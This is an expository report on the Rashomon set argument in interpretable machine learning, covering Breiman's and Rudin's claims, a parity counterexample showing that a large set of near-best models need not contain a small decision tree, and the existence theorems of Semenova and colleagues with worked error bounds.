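# Can the Rashomon set argument be proved? Theory and evidence on accurate interpretable models

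## What the Rashomon set argument says

The Rashomon set argument concerns predictive models, the formulas and procedures that banks, hospitals and courts use to estimate who will repay a loan, fall ill again or commit another offence. On many such problems, quite different models predict about equally well. The collection of near-best models is called the Rashomon set, after the film *Rashomon*. The argument is that when this set is large, at least one model in it is probably simple enough for a person to read and check, so people can have a model they understand without giving up accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, set out the argument in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), and a journal published a revised version in 2019.

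The argument sounds plausible, but whether anyone can prove it depends on the exact meanings of "model", "accurate", "large" and "interpretable". Most of these words have a technical sense.

### Predicting who will default

Suppose a lender keeps records on 1,000 past borrowers. Each record holds a few features (income, debt as a share of income, late payments in the last year) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). A model is any rule that turns the features into a prediction. The rule can be short, such as "predict default for anyone with two or more late payments", or long, such as a formula with ten thousand terms.

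To compare models the lender needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The simplest loss charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the late-payments rule gets 251 of the 1,000 borrowers wrong, its average loss is 0.251. That average over the data at hand is the model's empirical risk. The lender, though, already knows what happened to those 1,000 people and cares about the next applicant. The true risk is the expected loss on new cases from the same source. Write $x$ for a borrower's features, $y$ for the outcome, $f$ for the model and $\phi$ for the loss, and the two quantities are

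$$\hat L(f) = \frac{\phi(f(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \phi(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}, \qquad L(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(f(x), y)].$$

The hat marks the quantity computed from a sample of $n$ cases. Computing the quantity without the hat would require the full distribution of borrowers, which nobody knows.

A learning method searches a hypothesis space, the set of all models it may choose from, such as all decision trees with at most four leaves. (A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and its leaves are the end points, each of which gives a prediction.) A richer hypothesis space lets the method fit the sample more closely, but past some point this makes its predictions on new cases worse. For example, a model that stores all 1,000 borrowers and looks up the answer has zero empirical risk but is useless for a new borrower. This failure, in which a model matches accidents of the sample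 that will not recur, is called overfitting.

The usual safeguard is to test a model on cases that were not used to fit it. In cross-validation, the lender splits the records into, say, ten parts, fits a model on nine of them, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used once for testing. The average of the ten errors is a far more reliable estimate of true risk than the error on the fitting data.

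### Interpretable models and black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if someone keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is a black box only because its owner does not publish it. She writes that, judging by its documentation, the formula would be readable if it were public.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that make it useful to a person or faithful to what is known about the domain. For tables of meaningful features, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few terms or few leaves, because people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, because a model that used only five pixels would be no clearer. She concludes that there can be no all-purpose definition. *No silver bullet* also observes that the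 term has no rigorous definition, despite being extremely popular, but treats this as a defect. Rudin's loose definition seems reasonable for everyday use, but a proof requires a precise one, so the theorems replace "interpretable" with membership of some simple class, such as trees with few leaves.

An interpretable model also differs from a black box that is explained afterward. Researchers in "explainable" machine learning often keep the black box and fit a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin objects that an imitation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 percent, and the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

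### Where the name comes from

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same, near-minimal error. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four people witness the same incident and then tell a court different stories.

His plainest example is a linear regression that uses five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. He wrote out three equations as an illustration. One variable appears in two of them and the others appear only once, so each equation implies a different explanation of what drives the outcome. Decision trees and neural networks behaved the same way. When he removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data, he could get a quite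 different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data from random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions, all about equally good.

Breiman mostly saw this as a nuisance, because the variables an analyst reports as important may depend on which equation the analyst happened to fit. He proposed combining many competing models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) raises the worry that many different combinations may also fit well, which would leave the ambiguity in place. Later writers have studied the same phenomenon as "multiplicity" or, in D'Amour's *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), "underspecification".

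Breiman did not conclude that one of the many good models would be simple. In the next section of his essay, he argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many randomly varied trees. For the smaller data sets, he left out a random tenth of the data, measured the error there, and averaged over 100 repetitions. On data about handwritten or printed letters, the single tree got 12.4 percent of test cases wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. On diabetes data the gap was much smaller, with error rates of 25.3 percent for the tree and 24.2 percent for the forest. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

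Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman already had the answer to his own dilemma, because a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together. She adds that his single trees came from CART, a 1984 program he helped write. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole, so a mediocre CART tree is not evidence that no good small tree exists. This reasoning is valid, but it does not show that a good small tree exists for the letters data, and Rudin limits her claim to problems with enough noise in the outcomes.

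### The belief Rudin was arguing against

Breiman's view became the common one. Rudin reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding call by DARPA, the American military research agency, that depicts a trade-off between how well methods predict and how well people can understand them. She points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She objects that researchers who believe the trade-off always holds do not try to build an interpretable model.

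Her best illustration is a 2018 lending contest that used credit records from the scoring company FICO. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), one team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues ran seven kinds of model on the same 23 features. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees so that each corrects the ones before, reached 72.3 percent accuracy on test data. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2 percent, and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, reached 73.1 percent. The interpretable entry, an additive risk model, reached 73.8 percent. All of these differences are within the spread across test folds.

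The models differed in how much they relied on each feature. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18 percent and that of logistic regression by 2 percent. Scrambling the feature for how heavily a borrower uses revolving credit raised their losses by 3 percent and 23 percent, respectively. This is an example of Breiman's effect on real data, and one of the accurate models is interpretable.

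One contest cannot refute a general belief, and Rudin's denial is narrower than it first sounds. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. They deny only that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which they consider broader than smallness. This concession matters for a proof because the theorems use smallness or something close to it.

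The belief also still has serious defenders. *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on medical statistics that favours transparent methods, gives a hypothetical example of a five-variable model that catches 75 percent of imminent cardiac arrests and an unreadable one that catches 85 percent. Part of the essay's response is that such gaps often come from too little work on the readable model. Anyone about to take on that work would want a reason to expect it to succeed.

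### The argument itself

The Rashomon set argument is meant to supply that reason. Rudin supposes that the data permit a large set of reasonably accurate models. Because the set is large, "it often contains at least one model that is interpretable", and that model is then accurate as well as interpretable.

She argues that a finite data set cannot single out one best model, so there may be many close-to-optimal models that disagree on individual cases. She suspects that this is common because very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, often reach similar accuracy on the same data. If the good models are numerous and diverse enough, simpler functions can probably approximate some of them well. Such a function would be nearly as good as the model it approximates, so it would also belong to the set.

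Rudin calls this a technical argument and distinguishes it from Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are to be preferred. Her argument does not require nature to be simple, whereas someone relying on the maxim might say that accurate simple models exist because nature is simple. Whether a borrower defaults may depend on a hundred circumstances of health, family and luck, and the true mechanism may be very complicated. But 1,000 records with three features each contain too little information to distinguish that mechanism from a number of cruder rules, one of which may be short enough to fit on an index card.

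The words "often" and "probably" are necessary because a Rashomon set can be enormous and still consist entirely of unreadable models. Versions of the claim differ greatly in strength. In a 2022 conference paper, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr set the definitions and turned the last step into theorems by adding assumptions about how well the simple models cover the complicated ones.

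### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Let $F$ be the hypothesis space and $\hat f$ the model in it with the lowest empirical risk. Choose a tolerance $\theta \ge 0$, the extra loss that a model may have and still count as good. The Rashomon set is

$$\hat R_{\text{set}}(F,\theta) = \{\, f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the hypothesis space that lies in this set. For a finite space in which every model counts equally,

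$$\hat R_{\text{ratio}}(F,\theta) = \frac{|\hat R_{\text{set}}(F,\theta)|}{|F|}.$$

For a continuous space, volumes replace the counts. More generally, one can put a prior (a weighting) on the models and add up the weight inside the set.

In this example, the lender's hypothesis space contains only ten finished models, all built elsewhere before anyone looked at the 1,000 records. The error rates are invented.

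| Model | Error on the 1,000 borrowers | Within 2 points of the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone repays | 30.0% | no |
| Default if debt exceeds 40% of income | 27.2% | no |
| Default if two or more late payments | 25.1% | no |
| Scorecard with three point values | 23.0% | no |
| Neural network | 22.9% | no |
| Decision tree with four leaves | 22.3% | yes |
| Logistic regression | 21.9% | yes |
| Generalized additive model (a sum of separate functions of single features) | 21.2% | yes |
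| Random forest of 500 trees | 20.8% | yes |
| Boosted trees | 20.4% | yes |

The best model misclassifies 20.4 percent of borrowers. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the cut-off is 22.4 percent and five of the ten models pass, so the Rashomon ratio is 0.5. The four-leaf tree, which fits in two lines of text, is among the five. A lender could use it by accepting 19 more mistakes per 1,000 borrowers than the best model makes.

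Lowering the tolerance to one point removes the tree from the set and leaves the additive model as the most readable member. At half a point, only the forest and the boosted trees remain, so the lender has no interpretable choice. At the original tolerance, adding ten models too inaccurate to enter the set halves the ratio to 0.25 but doesn't change the set, which still includes the four-leaf tree. So the ratio is at most a clue to whether the set contains an interpretable model. Semenova and her co-authors propose using it as such a clue before starting a difficult search.

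The choice of benchmark also matters. Rudin's original paper measured closeness to the best accuracy of boosted decision trees, whereas the 2022 definition uses the best model in the hypothesis space. If that space includes the look-up model with zero errors, the cut-off falls to 2 percent and all ten models in the table fail. The definition is informative only for spaces too restricted to memorize the sample.

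### Sample and population

Everything in the table comes from one sample, so the five models form an empirical Rashomon set. The true Rashomon set has the same form with true risks in place of empirical ones:

$$R_{\text{set}}(F,\gamma) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \gamma \,\},$$

where $f^*$ has the lowest true risk in $F$ and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. The lender wants a model from the true set, because it contains the models that will do well on new applicants. As Semenova and colleagues remark, nobody can ever explore it.

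With 1,000 borrowers, chance typically shifts a measured error rate near 21 percent by a little over one percentage point. The four-leaf tree passed by a tenth of a point and the neural network failed by half a point, so another sample of 1,000 borrowers could easily reverse both results.

Some papers use "empirical Rashomon set" differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses it for the near-optimal models reached by a particular collection of training runs, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses it for a finite subset that stands in for the full set. Such a subset can miss a simple model that the full set contains, so failing to find one there is weak evidence that the full set has none.

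### Why a Rashomon set is not a flat minimum

Rudin describes the Rashomon set as related to, but different from, the idea of a flat minimum in neural networks. If the loss is a landscape over all settings of a network's parameters, and training is a walk downhill, then a flat minimum is a wide valley floor, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss.

A flat minimum is one connected region, whereas a Rashomon set can include models from many separate minima, even narrow ones. Breiman's 32 network solutions would all belong to one Rashomon set at a modest tolerance, though each sat in its own minimum. A flat minimum also requires parameters that vary continuously, while a Rashomon set is a set of functions and so can be defined for decision trees, which have no gradient. The argument depends on this difference because every model in the minimum around a trained neural network,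 however wide, is the same network with different parameter values and is about as hard to read. The four-leaf tree can only appear in a set that includes different kinds of model.

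## What a proof would have to prove

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the argument in a few sentences of prose. A proof would have to state every step, including steps 4 and 5 below, which the paper leaves implicit.

1. Many models predict the data almost as well as the best one does.
2. These models are diverse, meaning that their predictions differ from one another.
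3. A large and diverse set of models contains some that lie close to simple models.
4. A simple model that lies close to a near-best model is itself near-best.
5. People can understand the simple models in question.

If all five hold, an accurate interpretable model exists.

Whether many models do well depends on the dataset and hypothesis space, and researchers can try to measure it. Diversity is harder to establish. Rudin infers it from the similar accuracy of very different methods, but two models of different form can still give almost every borrower the same prediction. Error rates also limit diversity. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one is wrong, so two models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time can disagree on at most 10 percent of cases. Two models that are each wrong 27 percent of the time, roughly the error rate on the FICO data, can disagree on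 up to 54 percent.

If the loss just counts mistakes, simple arithmetic shows that a model close enough to an accurate one is also accurate. Suppose a small tree disagrees with the lender's random forest on 16 of the 1,000 borrowers. The forest gets 20.8 percent wrong, so the tree gets at most 22.4 percent wrong, which is just inside the cut-off. But a tree can be accurate without being close to the forest. It could disagree with the forest on 155 borrowers, with the forest right about 85 of them and the tree right about 70, and it would make only 15 more mistakes, which is still inside the cut-off. A proof that relies on closeness therefore uses a stronger condition than the conclusion requires.

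Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that imitating one fixed model with a simpler one will probably reduce accuracy, whereas fitting noisy labels with a simpler model generally will not. The third step can survive this apparent objection, even though it relies on imitation, because it only requires a simple model close to some member of the set, no matter which.

### A large Rashomon set with no small tree in it

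The argument's weakest step is inferring simplicity from size and diversity. The example below is original to this report.

Suppose each record consists of ten yes-or-no answers, or bits, and all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. The label is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd and 0 if it is even, a rule called parity. Changing any single answer flips the label.

Now take all functions that differ from parity on at most 5 percent of the inputs, which means on at most 51 of them. Each such function corresponds to a choice of which inputs to get wrong, so their number is

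$$\sum_{k=0}^{51}\binom{1024}{k} > 10^{80}.$$

Let the simple class be the decision trees of depth three, which test at most three bits of any record. A full tree has seven tests, each on one of ten bits, and eight leaves, each with one of two labels, so there are at most $10^7 \times 2^8$, or about 2.6 billion, such trees. Let the complex class consist of the near-parity functions and all these trees. The best model is parity, which makes no errors. At a tolerance of five percentage points, the Rashomon set contains every near-parity function, so the Rashomon ratio is greater than $1 - 10^{-70}$.

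Yet none of the trees is in the set. An input reaches a leaf after at most three questions, which leaves at least seven bits unchecked. The inputs in a leaf can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in one unchecked bit. They have opposite labels, but the leaf gives both the same prediction, so it is right about exactly one of them. Every leaf is therefore right half the time, and so is every tree.

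The same reasoning applies to every tree that tests at most nine bits of any input. A leaf can do better than chance only if all ten bits are tested on the way to it, and such a leaf covers a single input. A tree that matches parity to within 5 percent can be wrong on at most 51 of the 1,024 inputs. The other leaves are wrong on half their inputs, so they can cover at most 102. The tree therefore needs at least 922 single-input leaves, which is far too many for it to be readable.

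The argument fails at step 3. A small tree differs from parity on half the inputs, and a near-parity function differs from parity on at most 5 percent, so the tree and the near-parity function differ on at least 45 percent. The Rashomon set is enormous, but every function in it is far from any small tree.

One could object that the complex class is tailor-made. Replacing it with all $2^{1024}$ possible functions leaves the Rashomon set unchanged, still without a small tree, but lowers the ratio from almost 1 to less than $10^{-220}$. One could also object that near-parity functions are not diverse, since any two of them agree on at least about 90 percent of inputs. At a tolerance of 45 points, some members disagree with each other on almost 90 percent of inputs, and the set still contains no small tree. This second reply is weaker, though, because a model with 45 percent errors is not accurate.

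Label noise does not make the inference valid either. Suppose chance flips each label with a probability of 20 percent. Parity is then wrong 20 percent of the time, the lowest error any function can achieve, and a function that differs from parity on a share $d$ of inputs has an error of $0.2 + 0.6d$. At the same five-point tolerance, functions with $d$ up to 8.3 percent qualify, so the set can grow, but the small trees are still wrong half the time, which is too inaccurate to qualify.

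Few real datasets can resemble parity, in which no group of nine features carries any information about the outcome. A borrower's late payments, for example, help predict default even if the lender knows nothing else. So parity is not evidence that credit or medical data lack simple models. Rudin and her co-authors concede that one can easily construct extremely small Rashomon sets by generating the labels from a complicated function without noise, but parity shows that even a large set does not guarantee a simple model.

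### Four theorems one might want

"An accurate interpretable model exists" is a different claim depending on which datasets it covers.

The strongest version of the claim covers every dataset. Parity is a counterexample for trees of depth three and a tolerance of five points. The only way to save the claim is to loosen its terms until it is trivial. If the tolerance is 50 points, every small tree is accurate enough on parity, and if a tree with 1,024 leaves counts as simple, parity has a perfect simple model.

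A conditional theorem covers every dataset that meets stated conditions. Semenova and colleagues have proved theorems of this kind. One of them assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model nearby, which is false for parity. Even a true conditional theorem saves work only if people can check its conditions without first finding the simple model.

Most people who cite the argument need a theorem about most real datasets. Semenova and her co-authors expect that conditions like theirs hold in many applications, but they consider this conjecture difficult to verify theoretically. It concerns many function spaces and how these interact with commonly occurring datasets, rather than just the structure of two specific function spaces, as a mathematical conjecture would. They therefore turn to experiments.

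They seem to be right, because "most" has no meaning until somebody assigns weights to datasets. If every possible labelling counts equally, the claim is false. The 1,024 inputs of the parity example can be labelled in $2^{1024}$ ways, and trees of depth three come within 5 percent of fewer than one in $10^{200}$ of them. But almost all of these labellings are patternless, and nobody collects data on patternless outcomes. A useful theorem would need a mathematical description of the problems that lenders and hospitals face, and its conclusion would be only as credible as that description.

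The narrowest version concerns one given dataset, and here a proof can be as simple as producing the model. For the FICO credit data, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show a decision tree with seven leaves, found by an algorithm in 8.1 seconds, that is about 72 percent accurate on both training and test data. The boosted trees did about as well, so an accurate interpretable model exists for these data. However, the benchmark is the best black box anyone trained, and a better one may exist. Test results also involve chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, puts a model's true error within 4.3 points of its measured error on 1,000 fresh cases, with 95 percent confidence, and that margin is wider than most tolerances people would choose.

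Proving that no such model exists is harder, because one example no longer suffices, but for small models it is sometimes possible. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for rule lists, meaning sequences of if-then rules. It minimizes

$$\frac{\text{number of misclassified cases}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f),$$

where the size is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the error one would accept to save a rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a three-rule list and proved it optimal in under a minute. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

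A proof of optimality also limits how accurate any other list can be. If the lowest possible value of the formula is $V$, then any list with $k$ rules has an error of at least $V - \lambda k$. Suppose $V$ is 0.36 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. Every five-rule list then gets at least 31 percent of the cases wrong. If a black box gets 25 percent of the same cases wrong, every five-rule list has an error rate at least six percentage points higher.

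This kind of proof could matter for regulation. Rudin discusses a possible rule that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could then sell a black box only where no such model exists, and a general theorem about most datasets would not settle whether one exists for a particular task. She also offers a weaker rule requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would have to try those methods honestly, but not prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists.

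### How the wording varies

Different published statements of the argument use different ones of these versions. Rudin's original wording, "often contains", is a hedged claim about real datasets, and she introduced its consequences with "If this theory holds".

Rudin and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 2021 survey, writing that under weak assumptions a large Rashomon set "must contain a simple (perhaps more interpretable) model". Their argument takes "large" to mean that the set contains a ball, meaning all the complex functions within some distance of a central one. If simple functions can approximate every complex function well, one of them must lie inside the ball. The near-parity functions form such a ball, with parity at the centre and a radius of 5 percent. Small trees cannot approximate them, so the ball contains no small tree. The argument therefore depends mainly on the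 assumption about approximation, which is weak only if the simple class is rich enough. Elsewhere in the survey, they wrote only that a large set makes it more likely that some of its models are interpretable.

In 2022, Semenova and her co-authors wrote of datasets in general that a large Rashomon set contains many accurate models and "perhaps at least one of them is the simple model we desire". Later in the same paper, they state more firmly that a large set does imply that a simple and accurate model exists when the dataset meets certain natural conditions.

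Rudin and colleagues make the boldest statement in their 2024 article: "Because there are many good functions, some of these functions are simple." Parity shows that this is invalid as a deduction, although they then state the approximation assumption and argue that it generally holds. They also write that knowing only that noise is present is enough to determine whether simpler models with good performance will exist. If this applies to every dataset, noisy parity is a counterexample. The claim is more reasonable for the tables of records the article concentrates on, but then it rests on experience with such tables and not on noise alone.

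In her doctoral dissertation, *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, Semenova (2024) claims to "formally show" that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for many datasets in high-stakes domains. The next paragraph of the abstract repeats the "perhaps" of 2022. "Formally show" seems too strong. To establish a formal result about many lending or medical datasets, someone would have to verify that those datasets meet the theorems' conditions. Experiments in which simple models do well are a different kind of evidence. The third chapter's title more carefully limits the existence of simple and accurate models to cases in which Rashomon sets are large.

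### What "interpretable" can mean in a theorem

All of these statements need a definition of a simple model. The definition usually limits the model's size, which can be measured in several ways.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves of a tree | Length of the whole model on paper | Effort for one case: a tree with eight leaves may ask up to seven questions |
| Depth of a tree | The most questions any case requires | Total length: a tree of depth ten may have 1,024 leaves |
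| Non-zero coefficients | How many features a person must look up | Awkward weights, such as 0.3172 |
| Small whole-number coefficients | Whether a person can add up the score by hand | Number of terms, unless that has its own limit |
| Length of the reason for one decision | What a rejected applicant needs to hear | Whether anyone can check the model as a whole |

Scoring systems combine two of these limits. Rudin reproduces one for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It has five terms, each worth one point or minus one, and a judge could calculate the score in seconds. The algorithm behind it searches whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10 and penalizes each nonzero one. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression would be easier, but she reports that this tends to produce inaccurate models. So a theorem about sparse models with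 real-valued coefficients would not automatically cover scoring systems.

The last row of the table comes from a lending example in an appendix to the same essay. A rule set might refuse a loan if the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade, or if there are at least four bad past trades, and so on through hundreds of conditions. A rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that she met. Rudin's assumption that the lender doesn't have to justify approvals matters because explaining an approval would mean showing that all the hundreds of conditions failed. A proof that used this definition could count a model of several pages as interpretable.

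Another approach is to ask how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about the model. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether three facts about her settle the decision, whatever the rest of her file contains. For a decision tree, the computer checks whether every leaf consistent with those facts gives the same prediction, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. For rule sets in general, answering this question can require deciding whether a logical formula is always true, which no known method does quickly in every case. This gives a principled reason to treat trees differently from other models. But it also classifies a tree with a million leaves as interpretable, because a computer can check them all in moments, even though a person can't.

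One could also start from axioms, a list of properties that any measure of interpretability must have. For example, deleting a redundant question should never make a model less interpretable. Another natural axiom is that renaming the features should make no difference, but this conflicts with Rudin's view, because she cares whether the features mean something to the people who use them. A four-leaf tree about debt and late payments is the same size as a four-leaf tree about "feature 17" and "feature 42", but a loan officer can check only the first. Axioms of this kind also rank models without setting the cut-off that an existence theorem needs.

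Rudin defines interpretability by constraints that suit the domain, which is broader than any of these. According to Rudin and colleagues, the constraints can include monotonicity (for example, more late payments never lower the predicted risk) and agreement with the laws of physics. A theorem can use such constraints only after somebody has written them down for a particular domain.

The 2022 theorems rely on another notion of simplicity. Semenova and colleagues judge the simplicity of a class by standard measures from learning theory, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the models in a class can label in every possible way. These measures describe how easily a class can overfit. A class that contains only one trained neural network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible, yet nobody can read the network. The theorems are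 about interpretable models only if the person applying them picks a class of readable models, as Semenova and colleagues do when they suggest scoring systems.

Every definition based on size has another loophole. If the analyst may add features, she can add the black box's output as a new column, and a two-leaf tree that checks this column is exactly as accurate as the black box. Parity also becomes easy if she adds the feature "odd number of yes answers". A theorem therefore has to fix the list of features in advance.

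Rudin, by contrast, recommends that analysts study a model, improve the features and try again. In her work on predicting failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reprocessing the data after interpreting the results. The most accurate predictors were sparse models that used features from this process. This suggests that her claim about data science as a whole is broader than any theorem about one fixed dataset. It may also be easier to satisfy, because a person who understands the subject can invent the feature that makes a small model work.

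### Objections from philosophers

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) focus their critique on whether people can always find such features. They dispute parts of Rudin's reasoning but do not directly reject her conclusion that researchers should put more effort into interpretable models.

They define the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. This claim is hard to refute because it could be true even if accurate interpretable models exist for most tasks. To deny it, Rudin would need to make a claim about every real task, and she does not. She writes that a complete black box could be necessary in some domain, although she has not come across a high-stakes application where it was. Much of the apparent disagreement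 is therefore about how common the exceptions are.

The critics' main argument is about "hidden patterns", by which they mean complicated combinations of inputs that carry predictive information. Rudin suggests that if a black box can use a pattern, a skilled enough researcher might be able to build an interpretable model that finds and uses it too. Crook and colleagues reply that the history of machine learning makes this unlikely in some fields. For decades, researchers designed features by hand for recognizing images and processing language, with inadequate results. Deep learning did much better because the networks found their own features during training. The critics add that some features may be impossible to design by hand. Almost everyone can recognize objects and understand speech, but nobody has written down the rules in terms of pixels or word fragments.

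This is a good objection to the argument in its most general form. Decades of failure don't prove that no simple model exists, but they are evidence that researchers won't always find one when they try. The objection is much weaker for lending or re-arrest, where the columns of the table already mean something. Rudin's claim that simple and complex methods tend to perform alike is specifically about structured data with meaningful features.

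For images, she relies on a different kind of interpretable model, a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. She says such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers derived them. This may address the critics' practical worry, but it changes the meaning of "interpretable". The network is still large, so a theorem about small trees or short scores does not apply to it.

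Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this difference as one between strong and moderate interpretability by design. The strong kind uses a simple model architecture, while the moderate kind typically combines deep learning with components that people can interpret. Grote, a philosopher of medicine, thinks the strong kind may not be feasible in clinical practice and the moderate kind is considerably more promising. His example of the moderate kind is a network that examines mammograms by imitating how radiologists reason from earlier cases. If he is right, the existing theorems are about the kind of model that hospitals are less likely to be able to use, at least for scans.

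Grote also argues that opacity is a problem only when it interferes with some purpose. The two purposes he names in medicine are making sure that a model still works outside its training conditions and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A clinician who could see this would reject the model, however low its measured error. On this view, whether a model is interpretable depends partly on who uses it and for what, so a proof about the model's form can establish only part of what a hospital wants to know. A defender of the Rashomon set argument can reply that a short model makes such faults easier to notice. That is plausible, but only experiments with people can test it.

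For some systems, researchers do not even have a candidate definition of interpretability. A researcher whose students compute Rashomon sets told AIhub that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability means for these models.

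## The existence theorems and the assumptions they need

Semenova and colleagues prove three theorems that connect large Rashomon sets to accurate simple models, numbered 5, 6 and 7 in their 2022 paper. All three concern a simple class $F_1$ inside a complex class $F_2$, such as single decision trees inside boosted trees, or scoring systems inside linear models. Theorem 5 assumes that a good simple model exists and derives the consequences. Theorems 6 and 7 show that one exists, given assumptions about where the simple models lie among the complex ones. The proofs below follow the paper, while the worked numbers and criticisms are this report's own unless otherwise cited.

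### Theorem 5: what follows if one good simple model exists

Suppose both classes are finite and the loss on any case lies between 0 and $b$. Let $f_2^*$ be the complex model with the lowest true risk, and let $\hat f_1$ be the simple model with the lowest training loss. Assume that the true Rashomon set of $F_2$, at tolerance $\gamma$, contains at least one simple model. Nobody needs to know which one. Then, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over the draw of $n$ records,

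$$L(f_2^*) - a_1 \;\le\; \hat L(\hat f_1) \;\le\; L(f_2^*) + \gamma + a_2,$$

where

$$a_1 = b\sqrt{\frac{\log|F_1| + \log(2/\epsilon)}{2n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_2 = b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{2n}}.$$

The middle term of the first line is the training loss of the best simple model, which a lender can compute after finding that model. $L(f_2^*)$ is the lowest risk that any complex model achieves on new cases, which nobody can compute. The tolerance $\gamma$ appears on the right because the simple model in the Rashomon set may be that much worse than $f_2^*$. The terms $a_1$ and $a_2$ allow for chance variation in the sample, and they shrink tenfold when the sample grows a hundredfold. The allowance on the left also grows with the number of simple models, but only logarithmically.

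The right-hand inequality follows in three steps. The simple model with the lowest true risk has a true risk of at most $L(f_2^*)+\gamma$, because the simple model in the Rashomon set does. This lowest-risk model does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its training loss can exceed its true risk. $\hat f_1$ has the lowest training loss of all simple models, so its training loss is no higher than that of the lowest-risk model.

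The left-hand inequality is harder to prove because $\hat f_1$ depends on the sample, and the model with the lowest training loss often has a true risk above that loss. The proof therefore applies Hoeffding's inequality to every simple model at once, which introduces the $\log|F_1|$ term. The true risk of $\hat f_1$ then exceeds its training loss by at most the left-hand allowance. Since $\hat f_1$ also belongs to $F_2$, its true risk is at least $L(f_2^*)$.

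Suppose the best complex model is wrong about 20 percent of new borrowers and the tolerance is two percentage points. Let the simple class be the 2.6 billion depth-three trees on ten yes-or-no features, and let $\epsilon$ be 1 percent.

| Records | Training error of the best tree | Upper limit on that tree's error for new borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.4% to 26.8% | 38.4% |
| 10,000 | 16.3% to 23.5% | 27.2% |
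| 100,000 | 18.8% to 22.5% | 23.6% |

The last column adds both allowances to 22 percent. It follows from the steps of the proof, although the theorem itself covers only the training loss. With 1,000 records it is useless, because predicting that everyone repays is wrong only about 30 percent of the time. (The two inequalities can also fail separately, so the printed proof gives both together with a probability of 98.5 percent rather than 99. This hardly matters.)

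The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes what the Rashomon set argument is supposed to establish. It implies that searching the simple class is worthwhile for a lender if a good simple model exists, but gives no reason to think that one does. The size of the Rashomon set does not appear in the bound. An earlier version of the paper, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), calls the assumption "unverifiable" because it concerns true risks.

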